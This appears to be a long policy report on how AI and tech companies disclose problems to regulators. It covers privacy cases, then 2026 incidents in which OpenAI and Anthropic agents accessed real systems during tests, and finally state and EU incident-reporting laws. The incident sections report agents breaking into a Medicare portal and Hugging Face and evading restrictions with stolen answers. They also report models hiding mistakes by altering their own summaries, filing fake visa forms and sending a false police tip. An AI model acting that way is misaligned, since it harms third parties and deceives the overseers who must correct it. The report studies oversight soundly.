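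| ChatGPT, Italy | Press reports of a breach | Emergency order, then a fine | Internal documents; privacy notices; objection form; age checks | 4 weeks to restore the service; 3 years to the ruling | €15 million fine annulled in March 2026 |
| Snap's My AI, Britain | Product already public | Preliminary enforcement notice | Revised impact assessment; evidence of safeguards | 11 months from the start of the investigation | Closed without penalty in May 2024 |

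### Disclosure before launch and disclosure under compulsion

Facebook, Google and Meta each told the DPC about a product before launching it in the EU, but they disclosed different amounts. Facebook and Google at first gave little more than a date, and Facebook's documents reached the DPC only after an inspection. Meta gave enough notice for the DPC to identify problems and for European regulators to agree on how the law applied. Counting all three as voluntary disclosures would hide that Facebook's and Google's came too late to be of much use by themselves.

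Early disclosure lets a regulator change a product while this is still fairly easy. If Meta had trained its model first, removing people's posts from the finished model would have been far harder than filtering them out beforehand. Compelled disclosure usually comes after the product has reached the public, but it can reveal more. OpenAI had to produce documents with dates, or explain why they had none, and the Garante could compare those dates with the launch date. In a friendly briefing on current safeguards, the regulator might never have asked what the company had done before the launch.

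The delays in these cases could discourage companies from giving early notice. Meta gave the longest notice and waited 11 months. Google gave a few days' notice and waited one month, while Snap's chatbot stayed online throughout its investigation. Much of the difference between Meta's and Google's waits is probably because Meta's plan raised harder legal questions than the launch of Google's Bard. Even so, these cases show little sign that telling the regulator early leads to a quicker answer. A regulator could change this by promising a decision within a fixed time to companies that submit complete documents well before launch.

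All of these products were also bound to become public. Facebook could not run a dating service without the DPC noticing, so it could choose only when to tell the DPC and how much to say. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how to get a developer to reveal a worrying test result that nobody outside the company suspects.

### Why the cases cannot settle which style works

Regulators choose their tools partly according to how a company behaves. The DPC took X to court because X would not stop, and it kept talking to Meta because Meta had stopped. If court action tends to follow bad behaviour, companies taken to court will look less cooperative than others, even if it improved their behaviour. Researchers studying American pollution inspections had the same difficulty, but they had thousands of plants to compare.

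It is also hard to tell which regulatory tool produced each result. Facebook postponed Dating after an inspection, and Meta paused after talks, complaints and pressure from several authorities. OpenAI changed its website under an emergency order, but the conditions resulted from discussions with the Garante. Snap rewrote its assessment while cooperating with the ICO and facing a possible ban.

Prominent cases are also a poor sample, because journalists report delayed launches and large fines but rarely hear about a company that quietly fixed a problem after a phone call, or one that talked to a regulator for years and changed nothing. The DPC says that several AI companies improved their products before launch, but it has not published enough detail for outsiders to compare them with companies it did not engage with.

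Circumstances changed between the cases as well. In 2020 few regulators had dealt with a product like ChatGPT, while by 2025 they had a common European opinion to apply. The results also differ in kind, and there is no obvious way to weigh an 11-month delay against a deleted dataset or a better impact assessment.

A regulator could collect better evidence by recording every AI product that companies bring to it, with the date of first contact, the documents supplied, and the changes requested and made. Researchers could then see whether companies gave the DPC more notice after it took X to court in August 2024. The comparison would be imperfect because other events around that time, including the European opinion that December, could also have affected how much notice companies gave, but it would include cases that never became public.

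## What AI developers told governments about incidents in 2026

Several AI incidents of 2026 might have stayed secret, unlike the products that privacy regulators questioned, which would have become public whatever the companies said. During tests and training, models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other people's computer systems, and some of the owners did not notice until the company contacted them.

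The table gives the main cases. A duty is "arguable" where lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act required a report.

| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Authority told | Who made it public | Duty to report | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | AI Office, July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | Arguable | AI Office demand for information; US Senate inquiry |
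| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | No incident report to the AI Office | Security researchers | Arguable | OpenAI disputed the allegations |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Before the press report | OpenAI chose not to disclose | Reuters, September | Doubtful | OpenAI promised reporting criteria |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | None specific to AI in Australia | Task force; possible criminal referral; parliamentary hearing |
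| Three organisations' systems (Anthropic) | From April | July | European Commission, July | Anthropic, 30 July | Arguable | AI Office demand for information; outside investigation |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August; accounts differ on the year | Late September | 8–9 October | Press and State Department, 9 October | No general US duty | White House demand for immediate disclosure |
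| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Philadelphia police, 9 October | No general US duty | Police rebuke; the same White House demand |

### Incidents that outsiders found first

Hugging Face revealed on 16 July that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI told the AI Office and then, on 21 July, the public. No other disclosure in the table came so soon after the company knew, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting, because Hugging Face had already found the attack and had every reason to keep looking for the attacker.

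OpenAI had filed no report with the AI Office on its agents' activity at RubyGems two months earlier. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the Act's definition of a serious incident is a poor fit for attacks by a model.

Legal uncertainty explains less in another case. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* recounts an early September Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then said it would write criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a breach, which its staff had until then been deciding case by case whether to report.

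OpenAI also said that its agents had behaved in unintended ways on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the research lab Transluce recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents that probably came from OpenAI. By the autumn, journalists, security researchers and at least one lab were looking for traces of OpenAI's agents, and the company had to assume they would find more.

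### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case is from Australia. On 23 November, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what they show. The portal involved publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. It belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

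An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved data that was not public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. Some reports, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, put the break-in on 18 July, a date the Associated Press has corrected in its own story. The July date makes OpenAI look a month quicker at finding the problem.

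OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia at an address the public can use to report security flaws. The five-paragraph email explained what the model had done, said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting.

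Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email on the day it arrived. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September. After the weekend they began testing the reported flaw, and the agency's security chief gave other technology executives an early warning. Staff confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

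Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, and so took 12 days to accept the briefing offered in the email. Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI that day. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready.

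OpenAI took about 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email to find the incident, and the other 29 to decide what to say about it. The government then took another nine days to tell its own senior officials. Services Australia was slow, but the message looked like another tip-off from the public, and agencies normally check a claimed flaw before alarming ministers. OpenAI could have avoided most of that delay with a phone call. Altman's meeting earlier in September with Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, was an even better opportunity to tell the government, but Marles said that Altman did not mention the incident.

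OpenAI first attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned that it was better to tell them early with partial information and to use the right channels.

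The explanation is believable, since OpenAI was sorting through an enormous number of records, but it is weaker as a justification because organizations in Europe already routinely reported data breaches in stages. OpenAI knew of a working way into a government server for at least 29 days without telling the people who could close it, and anyone else could have found the same flaw in that time.

Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. Despite its faults, the disclosure was a real self-report of an incident that the victim had missed for nearly three months.

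### Anthropic's two rounds of disclosure

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The search covered more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest case dated from April. In its post, Anthropic refers to OpenAI's disclosure and encourages other developers to run similar reviews, so one company's admission may have led to another's.

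The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, found the next incident itself. On 4 August it reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. Anthropic acknowledged this at the end of the month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the Institute's staff were running the test, they did not have to rely on Anthropic to report the incident. Supporters of continuous supervision want officials to have this kind of access routinely.

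Anthropic later agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. An outside investigator can check whether a company's account of an incident is complete, which a regulator usually cannot do from the company's own report.

The second round of disclosures came in October. Anthropic had looked for other cases as serious as those in July, found none, and then searched for milder ones. In late September, it discovered that its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website during tests. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the government about the incidents on 8 or 9 October.

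Reports conflict on when the models filed the applications. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, citing the New York Times, dates them between May and August 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but its breakdown is more specific. If PJ Media's breakdown is right, Anthropic took about 13 months to discover most of the applications, and the State Department never worked out where they came from.

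The other October case has firmer dates. On 18 July a Claude model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a website that collects information for the Philadelphia police, but a spam filter stopped it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and nine more to report it, so most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident.

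Anthropic's public report named none of the organisations involved because, the company said, some of them had asked it not to. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, so the authorities knew more than the public. The public learned about Philadelphia because the police issued a press release.

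Other developers have disclosed less. Meta made a statement in August, and Google confirmed an incident after a newspaper reported it. The Indian Express lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported such incidents months after they happened.

### OpenAI's September framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published its framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or limits. Services Australia had received the email about Medicare six days earlier, but Australian ministers had still not heard of it. The six cases OpenAI released with the framework did not include the portal case.

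Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks for cases that employees flag. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but there is no timetable for complex cases.

This would be a large improvement for milder cases. According to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered several of the six incidents on 25 May and published them 114 days later. Had it met a 12-day target, it would have published them by mid-June. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it often waited to collect several cases or added them to the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI now intends to publish incidents even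 when it has not fully fixed the behaviour.

The slow track has no deadline, even though it includes the cases in which someone outside the company most needs a quick warning. It is for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone there, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case presumably would have too. OpenAI could fix this by setting a short limit for telling victims and authorities, and a longer one for publishing a full account.

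The framework is also mainly a plan for informing the public. OpenAI said it was working separately on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, and wanted to develop more objective criteria with regulators and other developers. Until such criteria exist, outsiders cannot check whether the company has left out a case that its own rules would cover. OpenAI warned that the first six reports did not cover all known cases or the full range of severity.

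### How governments responded

Australia's response was the most severe. Albanese said the notification had come far too late and in an unacceptable way. His government set up a task force to examine whether anyone had committed a crime, and he said it would consider referring the matter to the police. The Associated Press's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the task force would also investigate why Australia's own security agencies had missed the breach. Much of what the task force knew about the agent's actions came from OpenAI. Australia has not announced a charge.

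In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The agency may be investigating because it has power over misleading claims. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company could be breaking consumer law if it advertises its safety while concealing known weaknesses.

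The White House responded to Anthropic within a day. Its Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had created on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. It called this process "not optional" and said it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The force named no penalty in its statement. It also called the activity Anthropic had reported "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, whereas Anthropic had called the effects minimal.

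A week later the unit's head, Jay Clayton, sounded more like a supervisor, telling an interviewer that government and industry needed a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue and that officials should stay informed without holding companies back. But in the same interview he promised the public a "cop on the beat" and said that developers were responsible for what their products did. His unit has 120 days from its creation to make recommendations, and he has said it is considering mandatory reporting. Meanwhile, federal agencies have published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

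Almost all of this criticism was about delay. That should encourage companies to report sooner, but it gives a company that finds an old incident in its files little reason to report it. Philadelphia's police counted the delay from the day the model sent the tip, so Anthropic would have been more than two months late even if it had called them on the day it found out. Counting this way gives a developer a reason to monitor its models as they run, but also a reason not to search last year's records, the problem that Pfaff and Sanchirico found with companies that audit themselves.

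Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, warns that the most candid reports may also be the most useful to prosecutors. Neither Australia nor the White House offered any assurance about how it would use what companies reported.

### Whether disclosure rose or fell

Disclosure increased after the first official reactions. OpenAI and Anthropic each made one major announcement in July. By October, OpenAI had published six further cases, told Australia about the portal and notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic had reported several new kinds of incident by then. There is no sign that the Senate inquiry or the threat of prosecution in Australia stopped either company from disclosing incidents.

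Pressure from governments may not have caused the increase. Both companies began searching their records in July or August, before most of the official reactions, and searches of that size produce findings for months. Some of the incidents dated from the spring or earlier, so the rise in reports does not mean that models misbehaved more often in the autumn.

Speed may be a better sign. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia what it knew. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip within nine days of finding it. That report came two weeks after Albanese's public rebuke, so Anthropic may have learned from OpenAI's embarrassment, and Kwon said OpenAI had. But these are two cases from two companies, and a false tip takes less time to investigate than a break-in. A fairer comparison would be with OpenAI's next report to a government about a similarly complex incident.

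### Why the companies disclosed

Legal duty explains little of the pattern. OpenAI told Australia about the portal, and Anthropic told American agencies about the visa forms and the tip, although no law clearly required either company to. Merken and Scarcella found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office, even though one could argue that it had a duty to.

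The law may still have influenced whom the companies told. Both companies informed the Commission in July, weeks before it gained its enforcement powers, and OpenAI had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. LawAI notes that the Commission has promised "increased trust" to companies that follow the code. A developer that will deal with a new regulator for years has reason to cooperate from the start, as Scholz's repeated game would predict.

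Fear of exposure fits more of the cases. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack once the victim knew of it, and stayed quiet about RubyGems and the wiki until others spoke. Fear of exposure may also explain the Medicare email, even though Kwon accepted that the breach might never have come to light, because OpenAI had other incidents to consider. If it had 100 incidents to hide, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of coming out, the chance of at least one coming out would be about 95 per cent. Journalists and officials would then ask about the others. A company in that position may do better to disclose them all, even though it could probably keep any single incident secret.

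Some of OpenAI's September reports are harder to explain this way. In one case, models altered their own working summaries during training to hide mistakes. Nobody outside the company could have seen this, but employees could have, and several people who had left AI companies were speaking publicly about their fears in September. OpenAI discovered the case on 9 July and published it 69 days later.

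Concern for reputation can lead a company to disclose incidents or to hide them. Altman spoke that month of a "great culture of transparent reporting", and Anthropic has long presented itself as unusually careful about safety, so both companies would look bad if someone else revealed their incidents. But a company protecting its reputation would also prefer to announce mild incidents when it chooses and keep quiet about serious ones. Amir and colleagues found that listed companies did this with cyberattacks. Anthropic says its wider search found nothing as serious as the July cases. That may well be true, but outsiders would need access like METR's to confirm it.

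Plans to sell shares also give a company mixed motives. Investors can sue over serious problems that a company hid when it sold them shares, so a developer has reason to disclose old incidents before the sale, but also reason to avoid bad headlines at that time. Anthropic had filed for a public offering by 27 October, less than three weeks after its second round of disclosures, and OpenAI had delayed its own. The timing of Anthropic's announcement fits the motive to disclose, but the search that led to it began in July, in the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

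The companies say they disclose for the sake of safety, and some of their actions support this. OpenAI gave Services Australia details of the flaw, which allowed the agency to close the portal and move its data. Anthropic stopped the automated test that had produced the false tip. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting, and said that its search of old records was costing more than US$500,000 a day. But a company concerned only with safety would have warned Services Australia in August. The companies probably had several motives, and because these mostly favored the same actions after July, we can't tell from these cases how much each contributed.

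### Incidents missing from the record

Every case in the table left a trace on a system the developer didn't own. The table includes no alarming test results, such as a finding that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen, and no losses of control that stayed inside the developer. Developers sometimes publish such test results when they release a model, but if one withheld a bad result, the public record would not show it.

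Most of the incidents that companies have reported are still not public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, but only a handful of the incidents are publicly known, and Anthropic withheld the names of those its models affected. Governments may have a fuller list. Researchers comparing how quickly companies report have to rely on the few cases that a victim, a journalist or a parliament revealed, and those are likely to be the worst handled.

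The record also makes companies that searched for incidents look worse than those that did not. OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and Anthropic has extended its search beyond cybersecurity tests to a much wider range of activity. A developer that keeps few logs, or has never reviewed them, has nothing to report and so appears to have a clean history. Anthropic's statement to the Australian committee that it knew of no incidents involving the country's government websites is informative only because the company had searched.

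As with data breaches, a second source would give a rough idea of what developers have not reported. Governments could search their own logs for traffic from AI agents and check how many of the intrusions developers had already reported. Australia has begun a review of government IT and cybersecurity systems that could include this comparison, although it would still miss incidents confined to a developer's own systems.

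## What current AI laws and proposals offer a company that discloses

By late 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws requiring frontier developers to report some incidents. Such laws are still rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that set both a deadline for reporting serious incidents and a consequence for failing to report. Two of the three are in the EU's AI Act. In October 2026 three US federal agencies added voluntary guidance.

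The table compares what each regime requires of a company and what the authorities can do if the company doesn't disclose. Under every regime, the company is the first to decide whether an event qualifies for disclosure.

| Regime | What to report | Deadline | Maximum penalty for silence | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, mostly harm that has already happened | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | AI Office can demand documents and test models |
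| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of internal risk assessments | 15 days; usually every three months for summaries | $1 million per violation, large developers only | No inspection power in the statute |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | 72 hours; every three months for summaries | $1 million, then $3 million | A new office can write rules asking for more information |
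| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| US federal guidance | Control incidents and near misses | None | None | None |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### Europe's deadlines and promises

The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without "undue delay" but sets no fixed number of days. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A developer that has not signed can argue about what "undue delay" means.

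Under the Code, a report is not an admission of fault. This may reassure a company that is still unsure what went wrong, but the AI Office and courts can still use the facts in the report. The Commission has promised "increased trust" in signatories without saying how much that is worth, though the Act does require it to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. An AI developer in Europe can't look up in advance how much a disclosure would reduce its fine, as an American factory can when it reports a pollution violation.

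The AI Act's clearest protection applies in its regulatory sandboxes. A company that follows the agreed plan and, in good faith, the officials' guidance will not receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act there, though it must still compensate anyone it harms. This goes further than the assurance Britain's data protection sandbox gave. But the protection covers only a project the company has already chosen to show officials, so it doesn't help a developer that discovers a problem elsewhere.

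The AI Office can also demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that hides an incident therefore risks the Office discovering it while investigating something else.

### One template in three states

California's law has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, so smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but face no civil penalty under the law if they fail to report.

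Under SB 53, companies report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts their reports from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymised totals. This partly addresses concerns about trade secrets and reputation. But SB 53 does not reduce penalties for companies that report, and it does not stop the attorney general from using a report as evidence.

The company also has to explain why the incident qualifies. New York requires this too, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For one kind of incident, the company would have to write that its model had behaved "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Lawyers for anyone suing the company would want to use that statement against it.

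State reporting deadlines run from different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company can argue that it has discovered an event but not yet decided whether it qualifies. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's 72 hours begin once the company has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same rule in Illinois. A reasonable-belief test makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by investigating slowly.

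The laws also require companies to report to different offices. Illinois companies report to the state's emergency management agency and to the attorney general, who alone can sue them for violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York companies will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. That office can pass reports to the attorney general, but it can also write rules and deal with the same companies year after year. This makes New York's system closer to supervision than Illinois's, which comes closer to sending each report straight to an investigator.

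### What silence would cost

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the authorities will discover an incident a developer has not reported, and that they would then impose the maximum penalty. The developer's expected penalty for not reporting is half that maximum.

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $0.5 million |
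| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $300 million |
| US federal guidance | None | None |

If scrutiny costs $4 million, as in the earlier example of the reporting condition, the state penalties alone cannot make reporting worthwhile. Even if discovery were certain and the state forgave everything the company reported, the company would spend $4 million to avoid a fine of $1 million or $3 million.

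In Europe the same company would report if it thought the chance of discovery was above 0.7 per cent. If reporting also delayed a product and cost $200 million in sales, the chance would have to be above 34 per cent.

These figures overstate the sanction a company should expect under the AI Act, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. Ireland's fine on Twitter for a late breach report was less than 1 per cent of the maximum. A fine of 1 per cent of the $600 million maximum would be $6 million, and at the same chance of discovery the expected sanction would be $3 million, which is less than the cost of scrutiny. Hiding an incident is worse than reporting it late, so the AI Office might well fine a silent developer a larger share of the maximum, but nobody can know until it has decided a few cases.

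The figures may also understate the threat from the states. California's cap applies to each violation, and a developer that hides an incident may also have broken its own published safety framework or made a false statement about risk. Three violations would raise the maximum to $3 million. State officials can also use other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. A company that hides an incident could also lose customers and face lawsuits, and some managers will obey a law simply because they don't want to break it.

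The 50 per cent chance is an assumption. It may be too low for a break-in that the victim notices, and far too high for a bad result from a private test. At 1 per cent, the expected sanction is only $6 million even with the full European fine, and at most $30,000 under any state's penalty.

A larger fine would help the states only with matters that companies have a duty to report.

### Incidents that the definitions miss

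Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the state laws would have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The two work at the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or copies or alters them, and this results in death or bodily injury
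- a catastrophic risk causes harm, which means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the part on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena find each of its conditions debatable. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to deceive anyone. The behavior must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. That condition was arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a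 real company. A materially greater catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was limited and far short of 50 deaths.

Arnold and Llerena object that the company has to report an incident only after judging that it shows a greater risk, but officials need the report to make that judgement themselves.

The rule on model weights leaves an even odder gap. If thieves copy the weights of a model that can help design a weapon, that part of the definition doesn't require the company to report until someone is hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that a developer may see the theft but never the harm, because the harm happens outside its systems. The company could stay silent for years and honestly believe it had complied. The paper proposes that companies report before any harm occurs when there is little time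 to act, the harm would probably be severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set an even higher threshold, tying safety incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The final version adopted California's definition, which at least covers deception before anyone has been harmed.

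The federal guidance defines incidents much more broadly. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. A control near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. Hoefer observes that the visa applications filed by Anthropic's models look like control incidents.

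The guidance leaves out actions caused by an attacker's instructions, which it treats as a different problem. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the guidance asks companies to share control incidents and near misses with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and another at the National Security Agency. The guidance is the only American document with a wide definition, and it has no penalties, so penalties apply only under the narrow definition in other American rules.

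Even when a company reports an incident, officials might learn little from the report. California asks for the date, a short statement describing the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know about the Hugging Face incident, such as how hard it was for the agents to escape, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before and how long it took to notice. New York's office could require such details by rule, but California's would have to ask the company to provide them voluntarily or rely on an investigation by the attorney general.

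### How a thin assessment pays

California and New York also require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is one of the few duties that could reveal a danger before it causes harm. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a company gains by assessing less, or not at all, if it has to report only what its risk assessment contains and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment.

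SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the developer can be fined for failing to follow it. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides how much testing to promise. If one developer promises to test each internal model every week for 20 dangerous abilities, and another promises a general review every three months, the first has far more promises it could break and far more results to summarise. The second can comply fully while sending the state a short, reassuring summary.

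The same thing happens when a company avoids consulting a privacy regulator by rating a project's risk as medium. It also resembles Pfaff and Sanchirico's problem of companies choosing not to investigate, except that here the law itself requires the company to send officials any investigation it does.

Arnold and Llerena mainly propose minimum requirements for assessments, which would stop the second developer from promising so little. These requirements could go out of date quickly, because the dangerous abilities worth testing for change with each generation of models, so Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have the power to revise them. Their proposal would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that officials learn about a problem without punishing the company that found it.

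Illinois's yearly audit only partly solves the problem. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as an independent audit of compliance with the law's framework requirements. An auditor can discover that a company skipped tests it promised, but may have little to criticise if the company promised very few.

### What the proposals add

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Most of the proposals combine trust with threat, though in different proportions.

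| Proposal | What relies on trust | What relies on threat |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent supervision | Engineers talk openly to officials they know | Officials can delay a release; the law bars companies that refuse supervision |
| Responsible reporting with safe harbours | Companies report voluntarily and expect protection | Sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting |
| Credit for near misses | Officials keep their promise of lighter treatment | Credit is worth having only if a company might otherwise face a penalty |
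| Private certification | Companies choose to join | Those that stay out remain open to lawsuits |
| Outside evaluators | The company lets them see its systems | They may find what the company left out |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can first raise a problem internally | Staff can go to the attorney general |
| California's "trust but verify" | Companies design their own safeguards | Government bodies check their claims |

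### Officials and evaluators inside the company

Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision, which gives officials wide discretion, only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risk of misused discretion, and supervision could succeed. The article concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

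Whether supervision is the only approach that would work depends on the danger. For attacks on other companies' systems, legislators could first try a wider definition and larger fines, since victims help reveal these incidents. The case for supervision is stronger for test results and internal use, which outsiders rarely see.

Supervision may also fail for lack of money. The main American body for testing AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. If each official cost $300,000 a year, including salary, equipment and security, placing ten at each of five developers would use up the American budget. A smaller team might not understand what engineers told it, and a company would gain little by being open with people who could not help.

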